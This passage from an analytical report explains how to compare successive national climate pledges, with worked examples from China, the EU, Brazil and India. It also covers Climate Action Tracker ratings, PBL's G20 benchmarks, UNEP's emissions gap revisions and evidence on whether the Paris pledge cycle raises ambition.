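China has pledged to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035, but the pledge doesn't state how high the peak is, so nobody can yet calculate how many tonnes it allows. If emissions peak at 14 billion tonnes, the pledge allows 12.6–13.0 billion in 2035. If they peak at 15 billion, it allows 13.5–14.0 billion. An extra billion tonnes at the peak makes more difference than the choice between a 7% and a 10% cut. The more emissions rise before the peak, the more China may emit afterwards.

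Comparing this pledge with China's previous one is harder still. The main targets for 2030 were a peak in carbon dioxide emissions and a cut in carbon dioxide per unit of economic output, while the 2035 target covers all greenhouse gases. To put both in tonnes, a scorer has to forecast economic growth and estimate emissions of the other gases. A sensible scorer would publish results for several possible peaks, then narrow them down once the official inventory shows when emissions peaked and at what level.

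The European Union has pledged to cut net emissions by 55% by 2030 and by 66.25% to 72.5% by 2035, both measured from 1990. For every 100 tonnes of net emissions in 1990, it may emit 45 in 2030 and between 27.5 and 33.75 in 2035. The 72.5% cut lies on a straight line from the 2030 target to a 90% cut in 2040, and the 66.25% cut lies on a straight line from the 2030 target to net zero in 2050.

These figures mean less if the EU can count cuts that it pays for in other countries. It has decided to let such foreign credits contribute to its 2040 target. If it also used them in 2035, each percentage point of credits would let Europe itself emit one more tonne for every 100 it emitted in 1990. Five points of credits would raise the weaker end of the range from 33.75 tonnes to 38.75. That is still below the 2030 level, but the credits would remove almost half of the promised reduction between 2030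 and 2035. Because the target is for net emissions, a scorer also has to estimate how much carbon Europe's forests will absorb.

### Choices a scorer must record

A UNFCCC decision requires countries to promote comparability and consistency when they account for their pledges. Countries still make many of the accounting choices themselves, and trackers add their own. Brazil's newest pledge shows how these choices can decide whether a pledge scores as stronger or weaker. The table uses Climate Action Tracker's current figures, in millions of tonnes.

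| | 2030 pledge | 2035 pledge, weaker end | 2035 pledge, stronger end |
|---|---|---|---|
| With land use | 1,200 | 1,050 | 850 |
| Without land use | 1,275 | 1,328 | 1,134 |

With land use, Brazil promises to emit 13–29% less in 2035 than in 2030. Without it, the stronger end of the range is 11% lower than the 2030 level, but the weaker end is 4% higher. A scorer could therefore call the new pledge either an improvement or a step back. To let others check the result, the scorer should record at least these choices:

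- **Land use.** The scorer should state whether the totals include forests and other land, and where any estimate for them comes from. Climate Action Tracker's *Brazil* uses the government's own projections, but warns that the results depend heavily on them because land-use emissions have varied so much in the past.
- **The end of the range.** A country that reaches the weaker end has kept its promise, so that end is the safer one for testing whether a pledge has been weakened. Instituto Talanoa's *Brazil's new NDC is paved by strong climate policies* (2024) treats 1.05 billion tonnes as Brazil's real target for 2035. If a scorer uses the midpoint for one version, the other version needs the same treatment.
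- **The conditional part.** Scorers should compare unconditional targets with unconditional ones, and conditional with conditional. Some texts make this difficult. Brazil's 2020 update said the country would need at least 10 billion dollars a year for its environmental challenges, and Climate Action Tracker could not tell whether the targets for 2025 and 2030 depended on that money.
- **Warming potentials.** These factors convert other gases into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Scientists have raised the standard factor for methane from 21 to 25 and then 28, so the same herd of cattle now counts for a third more than it originally did. Climate Action Tracker changed its factors in December 2018 and again in June 2025. Under the set it used in between, Brazil's 1.20 billion tonnes came to 1.18 billion, according to Climate Action Tracker (2024), and the 2035 range was 832–1,033 million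 instead of 850–1,050 million, according to Climate Action Tracker (2024). An entirely different measure can matter much more. Brazil also reports emissions by their effect on temperature after a set time, which lowers its 2005 total from 2.56 to 2.06 billion tonnes.
- **Traded credits.** Brazil intends to sell emission cuts to other countries within its 2035 range. It then has to add the sold cuts back to its own total, so that buyer and seller don't both count them. A scorer should say whether a figure describes emissions inside the country or the total after such trades.
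- **The inventory and rounding.** The scorer should name the edition of the inventory and keep enough decimal places. Brazil's first pledge rounded its 2025 ceiling to 1.3 billion tonnes, while the unrounded figure is about 1.32 billion. The difference of 20 million tonnes is larger than the whole amount in dispute in the Mexican court case.

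## Choosing what to compare the new pledge with

Once a scorer knows how many tonnes a new pledge allows, the next decision is what to compare that number with. Trackers use four comparisons, which answer different questions:

- The country's previous pledge shows whether the target rose.
- A current-policies projection estimates future emissions if the government keeps its existing policies and adds nothing. It shows whether the pledge requires anything new.
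- A straight line from the country's 2030 pledge to its own net-zero year shows whether the new pledge is consistent with its long-term goal.
- An external benchmark, such as an emissions path consistent with 1.5°C of warming, shows whether the pledge is enough.

India's 2035 pledge is a useful test because whether it counts as stronger depends so much on what it is compared with. In the version it submitted in April 2026, India promises to cut its emissions intensity by 47% from the 2005 level (previously 45%) and to get 60% of its power capacity from non-fossil sources (previously 50%). It also wants its forests and trees to absorb an additional 3.5–4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, up from 2.5–3 billion.

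### The previous pledge

India's new targets are stronger than its old ones on a simple comparison. But they apply five years later, so it is fairer to compare how fast emissions intensity has to fall under each pledge.

A 45% cut leaves intensity at 0.55 of its 2005 level, and a 47% cut leaves it at 0.53. The required decline between 2030 and 2035 is therefore:

1 − (0.53 / 0.55)^(1/5) ≈ 0.007, or about 0.7% a year

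If the economy grows 6.5% a year, emissions can grow by about 5.7% a year (1.065 × 0.993 ≈ 1.057), or 32% over the five years.

The earlier pledge required intensity to fall twice as fast as the new one does. India had already cut its intensity by 36% by 2020, according to *Q&A*, a guide to the pledge on the climate news site Carbon Brief (Chandrasekhar, 2026). To get from 36% to 45% by 2030, intensity had to fall by about 1.5% a year. At that rate, with the same economic growth, emissions could rise by 4.9% a year. To keep up that pace, India would have had to promise a cut of about 49% by 2035.

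The size of the slowdown depends on the starting year. Measured from 2005, the old pledge required an average decline of 2.4% a year, and the new one requires 2.1%.

The University of Maryland paper *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet* compares the two pledges at economic growth rates from 5% to 8%, using the same rate for both periods so that a change in the economic forecast doesn't look like a change in the pledge. At 5% growth, by the calculation above, emissions could rise 4.2% a year under the new pledge and 3.4% under the old one. At 8% growth, they could rise 7.2% and 6.4%. India's allowed emissions depend heavily on growth, but the new pledge is looser by about 0.8 percentage points in each case.

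The paper calls such loosening "substantive regression" and finds related problems in China's choice of reference level and the European Union's choice of what to count. It recommends that the experts working on the next global stocktake compare absolute emissions across successive pledges.

The university's Center for Global Sustainability finds a larger difference between India's pledges. CGS (2026) estimates that emissions can grow by 2–6% a year under the 2035 pledge. Its estimate for the 2030 pledge ranges from a 0.6% fall to a 2.3% rise a year. India's emissions have grown by about 4% a year over the past five years.

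All these comparisons measure the next five years from the 2030 target. If India does better than that target, the 2035 pledge requires even less. Climate Action Tracker expects India to cut intensity by 47–49% by 2030. India would then meet its 2035 intensity target five years early, and intensity would not have to fall any further.

### Current policies

A pledge has additionality if it requires more than would happen anyway. Climate Action Tracker includes this in its rule for classifying updates. It puts an update in the category "did not increase ambition" if the target did not rise, or rose only marginally. It does the same if the update looks stronger on paper but will not drive further reductions, because current policies already lead to lower emissions than the target allows. The rule has no numerical threshold for "marginally", so analysts have to use their judgment.

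India could abandon some of its existing policies and still keep its 2035 pledge. Climate Action Tracker estimates that those policies will cut emissions intensity by 54–59% by 2035, compared with the 47% India promised. It projects emissions of about 4.9–5.5 billion tonnes that year, while the intensity target allows 6.3 billion.

India's own agencies expect it to meet the other two targets without new policies. Chandrasekhar reports that a national power plan, published in the month the cabinet approved the pledge, forecasts 70% non-fossil capacity by 2035–36. The Forest Survey of India expects the additional carbon sink to reach 3.57 billion tonnes by 2030, which is within the target range for 2035.

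Converted into tonnes of emissions, India's clean power target allows slightly more than the country would emit under current policies. Climate Action Tracker's *India* (2026) starts from the current-policies projection, in which non-fossil capacity exceeds 60%. To work out what the target allows, it replaces some of the expected clean electricity with electricity from fossil fuels, which gives a total of 5.2–5.8 billion tonnes.

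Projections can be wrong. The lower end of Climate Action Tracker's range relies on an International Energy Agency (IEA) scenario in which emissions from India's power stations peak in 2030. The upper end uses the national power plan, in which those emissions rise until 2035. CGS is less sure that India will exceed its intensity target. It estimates that current policies would reduce carbon intensity by 40–57%, depending on whether the economy grows by 6% or 8.9% a year. If growth is slow, the 47% target might require new policies. CGS's estimate is not directly comparable with the target, though, because it covers carbon dioxide while the target covers all greenhouse gases. The evidence that the pledge adds nothing is strongest for power capacity, where the government's own forecast exceeds the target.

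PBL finds that China's and Russia's pledges, like India's, allow more emissions than their current policies are likely to produce, though it warns that the projections are very uncertain. When PBL adds up the world's pledges, it uses current-policies projections for these countries instead of their pledges. If it took every pledge literally, its global estimate for 2035 would be 6.0–6.8 billion tonnes higher and would exceed what it expects from current policies alone.

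Comparing a pledge only with projected emissions under current policies can penalise a government for acting early. Suppose two countries are each on course to emit 90 million tonnes in 2035. The first passes a law that will bring its emissions down to 70 million, then pledges 70 million. The second passes no law but pledges 80 million. Measured against current policies, the first country's pledge adds nothing and the second's adds 10 million tonnes of cuts, although the first country is cutting twice as much overall. The scorer can correct for this by also comparing each pledge with the projection from before the law.

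The same problem affects real comparisons. PBL finds that the EU, Japan and South Africa have pledged roughly what their current policies will deliver, while Brazil has pledged much more than its policies will deliver. Brazil may have a more ambitious target, or it may just lack the policies to meet it.

### The country's own net-zero target

PBL checks a 2035 pledge against a country's long-term goal by drawing a straight line from the emissions allowed under its 2030 pledge to net zero in the promised year. The 2035 pledge passes if its emissions are on or below the line. Rhodium Group used such lines in its *Rhodium Climate Outlook* to set expectations for G20 countries before they submitted their 2035 pledges. It noted that there is no "science-based rulebook" for deciding whether one country's pledge is aligned with the Paris Agreement, which is one reason to use a goal the country chose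 itself.

India aims for net zero in 2070. According to Climate Action Tracker, its 2030 intensity target allows 4.8 billion tonnes of emissions. A straight line from there to zero falls by 0.12 billion tonnes a year and reaches 4.2 billion in 2035. India's 2035 pledge allows 6.3 billion, which is 50% more.

PBL cautions that a straight line to net zero is a less suitable test for countries whose emissions have not peaked, so India's result may not be a clear failure. India could let its emissions rise for several more years and still reach net zero by 2070, although it would then have to cut them faster. The line is a more reasonable test for countries whose emissions are already falling.

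Governments can also make the test easier to pass by setting a later net-zero date or a weaker 2030 pledge, since either raises the line. If a country may emit 100 million tonnes in 2030 and plans to reach net zero by 2050, the line passes through 75 million in 2035. If it delays net zero until 2070, the line passes through 87.5 million. According to IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, 38 of the 41 advanced economies with a net-zero target have pledges that cut energy emissions at least as fast as their long-term goals require. This is good evidence that the pledges are consistent with those goals, but the net-zero dates could still be too late for 1.5°C.

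### Least-cost and fair-share benchmarks

An external benchmark avoids this circularity because the country being scored does not choose it. Trackers still have to divide the world's remaining emissions among countries, and they do this in two main ways.

The least-cost approach uses computer models to find the cheapest combination of cuts worldwide. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* (2021) divides the models' regional results among countries according to their population, output and economic structure, producing what it calls "modelled domestic pathways". These pathways show where cuts would be cheapest, but not who ought to pay for them.

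The fair-share approach starts with what each country owes. To estimate this, Climate Action Tracker combines studies based on different principles, including responsibility for past emissions, ability to pay, equal emissions per person and the need for development. When it began in 2009, it rated targets only by fair share. It added the least-cost approach in 2021 because the world's remaining carbon budget had become so small that even countries with a generous fair share could no longer follow a high-emissions path.

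Climate Action Tracker puts India's fair share of emissions in 2035 at 3.5 billion tonnes and its least-cost benchmark at 2.2 billion. It expects India to reach the fair share with its own resources and to make the remaining cut of 1.3 billion tonnes with foreign support. For rich countries, the fair share is usually lower than the least-cost benchmark. Some would have to cut their emissions to around zero within a decade to meet their fair share at home, so the tracker expects them to meet the least-cost benchmark at home and pay for further cuts abroad.

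India's pledge fails both tests. The unconditional intensity target allows 6.3 billion tonnes, 80% more than the fair share. The tracker treats the power target as conditional on foreign finance and compares it with the least-cost benchmark. The power target allows 5.2–5.8 billion tonnes, more than twice the benchmark.

The ambition gap is the difference between the emissions allowed by a pledge and by an external benchmark. Climate Action Tracker says that India's gap, measured from the conditional target to the least-cost benchmark, grows from 1.9 billion tonnes in 2030 to 3.9 billion in 2035. The tracker's own totals for 2035 give a smaller gap of 3.0 to 3.6 billion, but even 3.0 billion is more than 50% larger than the 2030 gap. The gap grows because the emissions allowed by the conditional target rise while the benchmark falls from about 2.9 to 2.2 billion tonnes.

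Climate Action Tracker also uses the least-cost benchmark for its "1.5°C compatible" label. A country can earn the label if its 2030 and 2035 targets are both below the 1.5°C path. It can also earn the label if its 2030 target is close to the path, its 2035 target is below it, and the country can reasonably get from one to the other. A government therefore can't earn the label by combining a weak 2030 target with an implausibly steep drop afterwards. For developing countries, the tracker tests the conditional 2035 target. Developed countries also have to provide substantial finance before the tracker considers their contribution fair.

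### Climate Action Tracker's country rating

The tracker combines several of these comparisons into one rating per country, using five grades from "critically insufficient" to "1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible". Each grade corresponds to how much the world would warm if every country made a similar effort. For example, "insufficient" means warming of less than 3°C, and "highly insufficient" means less than 4°C.

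According to Climate Action Tracker, it works out the rating as follows:

1. It grades one target against the fair share and one against the least-cost path. For developing countries, these are usually the unconditional and the conditional target.
2. If the country ought to fund cuts abroad, it combines the fair-share grade with a grade for climate finance.
3. It averages the two target grades.
4. It grades current policies against whichever benchmark is more favourable to the country, then averages that grade with the result for the targets.
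5. If the average falls between two categories, it chooses the poorer one.

Climate Action Tracker grades India's unconditional target and its policies "insufficient" and its conditional target "highly insufficient". If those grades count as 3 and 2 points, the two targets average 2.5, and averaging that with the policies' 3 gives 2.75. The tracker rounds this down to an overall grade of "highly insufficient", although two of the three grades are higher.

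Averaging can hide large differences between grades, as it did for Ethiopia. Under the 2021 methodology, Ethiopia's fair share placed no limit on its emissions, so its unconditional target and its policies both received the top grade. Its conditional target was rated "highly insufficient". The overall rating was "almost sufficient", a grade that none of the three elements had received.

The rating is also a poor guide to whether a pledge has become stronger. The method doesn't compare a target with the previous one, it leaves out the net-zero target, and it grades targets for 2030. A government could greatly improve its 2035 pledge without changing its rating. Brazil's rating fell even though its 2030 target stayed the same. Anyone judging a revision should look at the separate comparisons first.

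### The case for India's pledge

Many people in India consider these comparisons unfair. Ravi Shankar Prasad, India's former chief climate negotiator, and Mohana Bharathi Manimaran object to measuring every country against a common temperature goal in *Rethinking India's climate plan through equity, delivery and intent* (Mongabay India, 2026). India has 17% of the world's people but has produced only about 4% of cumulative global emissions. The United States has emitted nearly 6.5 times as much carbon dioxide as India since 1750 and still emits about six times as much greenhouse gas per person.

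They also point to India's record. India first pledged to cut emissions intensity by 33–35% by 2030, and it had achieved a 36% cut by 2020. In 2025 it reached its 2030 target of 50% non-fossil power capacity. Many richer countries are likely to miss their targets. CEEW (2026), a study by the Delhi research institute where both authors work, projects that three negotiating groups, including the EU, will together emit 9% more than their 2030 pledges allow and 19% more than their 2035 pledges allow.

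The fairness argument is a good reason not to judge India by the least-cost benchmark alone. It is weaker against Climate Action Tracker's fair share, which already accounts for past emissions and ability to pay. India's defenders could reply that the tracker has chosen the wrong mix of principles. They would have some support from PBL, which finds India's pledge consistent with 1.5°C under a rule that gives every person an equal share of emissions over time, including past emissions. But PBL warns that results under this rule depend heavily on the year the count starts.

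The objection about additionality still applies when countries bear unequal responsibility for climate change. A pledge that allows more emissions than current policies would produce requires nothing new, however small the country's past emissions. Prasad and Manimaran themselves call India's targets "calibrated to be achievable" and expect the country to exceed them.

Early delivery may mean that India works hard, that it sets easy targets, or both. Chandrasekhar quotes the Princeton professor Navroz Dubash, who sees a pattern in which India and China "under-commit and will overcomply". He thinks actual policies and investment are a better guide to progress than statements of ambition. A government that doubts it will receive enough foreign finance also has reason to promise cautiously. A scorer can report what India is doing and what it has promised as separate results, to recognise its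 delivery without crediting the new pledge for it.

### Fourteen G20 pledges

PBL's June 2026 study shows how much a result can depend on the benchmark. It took the unconditional 2035 pledges of fourteen G20 members, leaving out the United States because its pledge is no longer active. PBL compared each one with the line to net zero, with least-cost paths, and with three rules for sharing emissions fairly:

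- Ability to pay requires larger cuts from countries with higher incomes.
- Per capita convergence starts from today's distribution of emissions and gradually moves to equal emissions per person.
- Equal cumulative per capita also counts past emissions, so countries that have already emitted a lot get less of what remains.

PBL applied the least-cost approach and each fairness rule to two temperature goals. The first is a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C with only a small temporary overshoot. The second is at least a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C. Eight of the fourteen pledges are in line with their country's own net-zero target, and the table shows how many meet the other benchmarks.

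| Benchmark | 1.5°C | Below 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Least-cost path | 2 | 7 |
| Ability to pay | 0 | 5 |
| Per capita convergence | 2 | 9 |
| Equal cumulative per capita | 3 | 8 |
| At least one of these | 5 | 13 |

For 1.5°C, the EU and the United Kingdom pass both the least-cost and per capita convergence tests. China, India and Türkiye pass only when PBL counts past emissions. For 2°C, every country except Russia passes at least one test, although PBL had no least-cost results for Australia or the United Kingdom.

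The pledges are not nearly enough to stay below 2°C, even though thirteen out of fourteen pass, because the countries pass under different rules. Suppose a rich and a poor country can emit 100 million tonnes between them. A rule that starts from current emissions gives each of them 50 million. A rule that counts past emissions gives 20 million to the rich country and 80 million to the poor one. If the rich country pledges 50 million and the poor country pledges 80 million, each satisfies one of the rules, but together they will emit 130 million.

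This is why a scorer should not let each country choose its own fairness rule and then treat all passing scores as equivalent. *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges* studied such self-interested choices by assigning each country whichever of three fairness principles was least strict for it in 2030. To test whether the pledges are collectively enough, a scorer has to apply one rule to every country, or show the results under several rules and state that they cannot be combined.

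PBL's global figures also show why a pledge can improve on its predecessor and still fall further behind an external benchmark. If countries carry out their unconditional pledges, PBL expects global emissions in 2035 to be about 2.5 billion tonnes lower than under the pledges for 2030. But the ambition gap to the 1.5°C path grows by 6 billion tonnes, to 28–29 billion, because the path itself falls by about 8.5 billion tonnes between 2030 and 2035. The gap to the 2°C path grows by 5 billion tonnes, to 14–15 billion.

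The size of the gap depends on when the benchmark was drawn up. These paths assume that the world began making deep cuts in 2020, which it did not. PBL therefore repeated the comparison with newer scenarios in which the cuts start in 2025. Starting that late makes it impossible to keep the overshoot of 1.5°C small, so the new 1.5°C scenario allows a larger one. The gap in 2035 shrinks to 16 billion tonnes, although no government has promised anything more.

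A scorer who used the old path for one round of pledges and the new path for the next could mistake the change of path for progress. PBL avoids this by recalculating the 2030 gap with the newer scenarios. On that basis, the gap to 1.5°C grows by about 8.5 billion tonnes between 2030 and 2035.

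## Comparing results across rounds of pledges

A trend in scores across several rounds of pledges means little unless trackers asked the same question each time, about the same countries and against the same benchmark. Some of the best-known results fail at least one of these conditions, often for good reasons.

### Tallies of stronger pledges

By December 2021, the Climate Action Tracker had assessed 35 updates and judged 23 of them stronger than the pledges they replaced. Between 2022 and COP29, the UN climate conference in November 2024, it judged 5 updates stronger and 37 no stronger. On these figures, the share judged stronger fell from 66% to 12%.

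Part of the drop comes from how the tracker counted the European Union. The first tally counts it once, as "22 countries plus the EU". The second almost certainly counts each of the 27 member states, because the tracker analyses only about 40 governments and could hardly have assessed 42 updates otherwise. The tally's total number of countries also rose from 165 to 195, and separate entries for EU members would explain 26 of the additional 30. All 27 must be among the updates that were no stronger, because only five updates were stronger. If the EU counts once, the 2022–2024 result is 5 stronger and 11 not.

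| Period | What the tracker counted | As published | EU counted once | EU counted as 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To December 2021 | Stronger than before | 23 of 35 (66%) | 23 of 35 (66%) | 49 of 61 (80%) |
| 2022 to COP29 | Stronger than before | 5 of 42 (12%) | 5 of 16 (31%) | 5 of 42 (12%) |
| Since COP29 | 1.5°C compatible | 2 of 55 (4%) | 2 of 29 (7%) | 2 of 55 (4%) |

The share of stronger pledges fell under both methods. It halved if the EU is counted once, but the published figures suggest it fell almost to zero.

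The last row of the table isn't comparable with the earlier rows because the tracker changed what it reports. For the 2035 round, it reports how many pledges are compatible with 1.5°C instead of how many are stronger than their predecessors. A government could double its promised cut and still not be rated compatible with 1.5°C. The figures in that row date from March 2026, when the tracker had counted 133 submissions and the round was still open.

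The earlier tallies mostly covered 2030 targets, so the closest comparison in the latest round is whether governments raised those targets again. Climate Action Tracker's *Mid-year check on climate plans* reported that none of the governments the tracker follows had done so in their new submissions by June 2025, though only 11 of them had submitted a 2035 target by then. That November, its *Little change in warming outlook for four years* reported that almost none of the 40 governments had updated their 2030 target. Carbon Brief reported that 13 countries worldwide had updated their 2030 targets as of autumn 2025, and that together they produced less than 1% of global emissions.

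Governments clearly lost interest in raising their 2030 targets, but their main task in this round was to set targets for 2035. A country that left its 2030 target alone could still have promised steep cuts for the following five years. To extend the old tally properly, the tracker would have to compare each 2035 pledge with the country's previous one, for example by the annual cuts each requires.

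Tallies also give every country the same weight. The 69 countries that submitted updates between 2022 and COP29 produced 28.4% of global emissions, according to SDG News' *Global Climate Targets Lag*, so even if they had all strengthened their pledges, most emissions would have been unaffected. Tallies don't show how much a pledge changed either. Brazil got the same label for weakening its pledge in 2020 and for restoring it in 2023. A scorer can avoid both problems by publishing the total change in tonnes next to the number of countries.

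### Changes of method in the 2025 Emissions Gap Report

Estimates of future warming combine all the pledges and policies into a single number, which is easy to compare from year to year. But the estimates also depend on models and emissions data, and researchers keep revising both.

In 2025 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) lowered its projection of warming under current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C. Governments had earned only part of that improvement. According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), new policies and pledges accounted for two-thirds of the 0.3°C, and changes of method for the rest. UNEP also expected the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel about 0.1°C of the progress. That leaves:

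0.3 − 0.1 (method) − 0.1 (US withdrawal) = 0.1°C

The emissions gap for 2030 shrank slightly in the same edition, although no G20 country had strengthened its 2030 target. Carbon Brief reports that UNEP attributed the decrease to updated emission trends and changes of method. For 2035, new pledges helped narrow the gap between the conditional pledges and the 1.5°C path by 4 billion tonnes from a year earlier, but UNEP expected the US withdrawal to add 2 billion tonnes back.

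UNEP was right to use better data and to say how much of the change came from its own revisions. Without that breakdown, a reader could have credited governments with three times as much progress as they had made. A tracker that revises its model can produce this breakdown by running last year's pledges through this year's model. Any difference from last year's published result comes from the method, and the rest of the change comes from governments.

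### The new 1.5°C scenario

In October 2026 UNEP replaced its 1.5°C benchmark scenario. If governments carry out all their pledges, including the conditional ones, the emissions gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes against the new scenario, compared with 25 billion against the old one. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reposts UNEP's summary, gives both figures. The new scenario makes the gap 9 billion tonnes smaller, which is about 15% of the world's current annual emissions.

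UNEP, like PBL, used newer scenarios because the old ones assumed cuts from 2020 that never came. Jendrischik (2026), in *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, notes that emissions are now almost 80% above the level that the old scenarios prescribed for 2030. The new scenario starts the cuts in 2025 and also has feasibility limits. According to Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP report, the near-term growth of solar, wind, nuclear power and carbon storage has to reflect current trends and planned projects, and bioenergy use must not threaten biodiversity or food security.

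A simple example shows how a later start makes the gap smaller. Suppose the world emitted 100 units in 2020 and had to cut 5 units a year from then on, reaching 25 units in 2035. If emissions instead stay at 100 until 2025, a new path might require cuts of 6 units a year, reaching 40 units in 2035. If governments have pledged to emit 85 units in 2035, the gap is 60 units on the old path and 45 on the new one. It is a quarter smaller even though the pledges are the same and the world now has to cut emissions faster.

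UNEP's real figures follow this pattern. The old path required cuts of 5.0% a year, while the new one requires 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035. It also leads to more warming, with a 66% chance of limiting the peak to 1.7–1.8°C, compared with 1.6°C before, and only about an even chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. To bring it back down, the world would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP is unsure whether that is possible. Rogelj warns that the smaller gap is "NOT a sign of progress", because it shrank when the benchmark got worse.

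Critics could fairly object that UNEP has rewarded governments for delay. The longer governments fail to cut emissions, the higher the path that scientists can still call achievable, and the smaller the measured gap. Every five years of emissions at the current level add around 0.1°C to peak warming, and UNEP expects the new path to become unachievable too unless deep cuts begin immediately. If UNEP then replaces that path with a higher one, the gap could shrink again.

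But keeping only the old scenario would have been worse. A benchmark that nobody can meet gives governments no usable target for 2035, and a pledge that fits the best remaining option would miss it just as one that falls far short would. A tracker can instead report both the old and new benchmarks in the year of the change, as UNEP did in a chart of the 2035 gap. Statistical offices use a similar overlap when they change the basket of goods in a price index.

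With both figures, later readers can compare results measured against the same path. If UNEP reports a gap of 15 billion tonnes next year on the new path, the pledges will have improved by 1 billion tonnes since 2026, not 10 billion. To compare 2026 with earlier years, readers should use the 25 billion. It also helps to recalculate earlier results with the new benchmark, as PBL did in its study of the G20. A tracker that still publishes the old gap occasionally also keeps a record of what was lost to delay.

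The Climate Action Tracker has changed its benchmark too. In its November 2026 update, it describes "Paris-aligned pathways", in which warming peaks at around 1.7°C in the 2040s and then falls to about 1.2–1.3°C by 2100. If it regrades countries against these pathways, the number of "1.5°C compatible" pledges could change without any new submissions.

### The totals in late 2026

The two main sources of warming estimates disagree about whether the outlook improved over the past year. The table gives projected warming this century.

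| Source | Scenario | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker | Current policies | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |
| Climate Action Tracker | Targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker | The same, plus binding long-term targets | 2.2°C | 2.1°C |
| Climate Action Tracker | All announced targets | 1.9°C | 1.9°C |
| UNEP | Current policies | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
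| UNEP | Pledges | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |
| UNEP | Pledges plus net-zero targets | 1.9°C | 2.1°C |

For pledges combined with long-term targets, the Climate Action Tracker's warming estimate fell by 0.1°C while UNEP's rose by 0.2°C. Much of this difference arose because they accounted for the US withdrawal in different years. The Climate Action Tracker removed the US targets in 2025, which raised its estimate by 0.06–0.07°C that year. UNEP's 2025 edition still included the US pledge because the withdrawal would not take effect until January 2026. Rogelj attributes the worse result in UNEP's new edition mainly to the rollback of US policies, and Arab News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) also reports that the United States was largely responsible. Someone who compared only the latest changes would therefore mistake what is mostly a difference in timing for a disagreement about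 the pledges.

The tracker attributes the small rise in its current-policies estimate mostly to updated historical data and refined projections, so the rise is not evidence of weaker policies either.

UNEP and the tracker also express uncertainty differently. UNEP's 2.8°C is the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, and Jendrischik notes a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 3.4°C. The tracker gives a central estimate of 2.7°C with a range of 2.2–3.4°C. UNEP's central estimate would be lower than 2.8°C, so the two projections differ by more than their headline figures do. They are not fully independent, because UNEP's 2026 edition uses the tracker's data from 2025.

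The tracker's treatment of weak pledges also lowers its total. If a country's target allows more emissions than its current policies are projected to produce, the tracker uses the projection instead, as PBL does.

The UN climate secretariat estimates emissions, not temperatures. In its October 2026 synthesis, it estimates that emissions will fall 6% by 2035, or 9% with conditional targets, while UNEP estimates 11–15%. Some of the difference arises because the secretariat measures from 2019 and UNEP from 2025, when emissions were higher. If emissions grew by 4% between those years, for instance, an 11% cut from 2025 would be only a 7% cut from 2019 (0.89 × 1.04 ≈ 0.93). Both also have to make assumptions about countries that have not submitted a pledge. The pledges in the secretariat's synthesis cover 71% of global emissions.

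The secretariat's own results are hard to compare over time. A year earlier it had estimated a cut of 10%, which it raised to 12% in November 2025, as Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop* (2025) reports. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the earlier estimate still included the United States, and the secretariat had to model many pledges that governments had not yet submitted. The fall to 6% therefore does not mean that governments halved their promises. To find out what governments had changed, the secretariat would need to compare the old and new pledges of the same group of countries.

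The International Energy Agency looks only at energy, so its totals leave out most emissions from farming and forests. It concluded that the new round does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions. This conclusion is consistent with the tracker's finding, despite the differences in method, that the completed round of 2035 pledges left its warming estimate for those targets at 2.6°C.

### Whether the five-year cycle has raised ambition

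Projected warming has fallen a lot since governments adopted the Paris Agreement, but estimates of how much differ. UNEP says projections at the time were 3–3.5°C. Carbon Brief, reporting on the same UNEP study, says the policies of 2015 would have led to warming of just below 4°C. The lower figure probably describes the pledges of 2015 and the higher one the policies. If so, projected warming has fallen by 0.4–0.9°C under pledges, to 2.6°C, and by more than 1°C under policies, to 2.8°C.

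The secretariat's comparison is even more favourable. Mongabay India reports that scenarios from before 2015 had global emissions rising by 20–48% by 2035, whereas in its November 2025 update the secretariat expected a 12% fall. But the earlier scenarios assumed little or no climate policy, so using them as the baseline gives the treaty credit for policies that governments might have adopted anyway.

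Cheaper technology is another explanation. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago. The Paris Agreement may have encouraged some of the investment in solar and wind, and UNEP credits the treaty with a "pivotal" role. It also cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But none of this shows that a five-year cycle of pledges caused the policies, or that outside scoring made the pledges stronger.

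The tallies are some evidence that the pledge cycle works. Governments were due to update their pledges before December 2021, and 128 had done so by then. No new round was due between 2022 and COP29, and only about 43 updated theirs in that time, counting the EU once. The share of stronger pledges was also about twice as high in the earlier period. Deadlines seem to make governments submit something, though many submit late. Carbon Brief reports that 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for their 2035 pledges, yet most had submitted one by late 2026.

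However, the Climate Action Tracker did not find another clear improvement in the 2035 round, which suggests that the cycle does not reliably raise ambition. It says climate action has essentially stalled for five years because steps forward and backward have cancelled each other out. Its estimate for current policies has returned to its 2021–2024 level. The round in 2020 and 2021 may have been unusual, or governments may have made the easiest promises first.

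The stall also casts doubt on the idea that scoring itself makes pledges stronger. The tracker has rated governments since 2009, so they faced its criticism both when many raised their targets and when hardly any did. Scoring might still have prevented worse backsliding, but the totals can't show whether it did.

Brazil is probably the best evidence that public criticism influences pledges. Critics of its 2020 update identified a specific fault and proposed the fixed ceiling as a remedy, which the government adopted in 2023. But in 2022 Brazil had elected a new president who campaigned on protecting the Amazon, and he might have restored the ceiling without pressure from trackers.

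To isolate the effect of scoring, a researcher would need to estimate what the same governments would have pledged without it. They could compare the 40 or so countries that the tracker analyses with the many it only lists. But they would have to score the listed countries themselves, and the analysed countries are much larger emitters on average.

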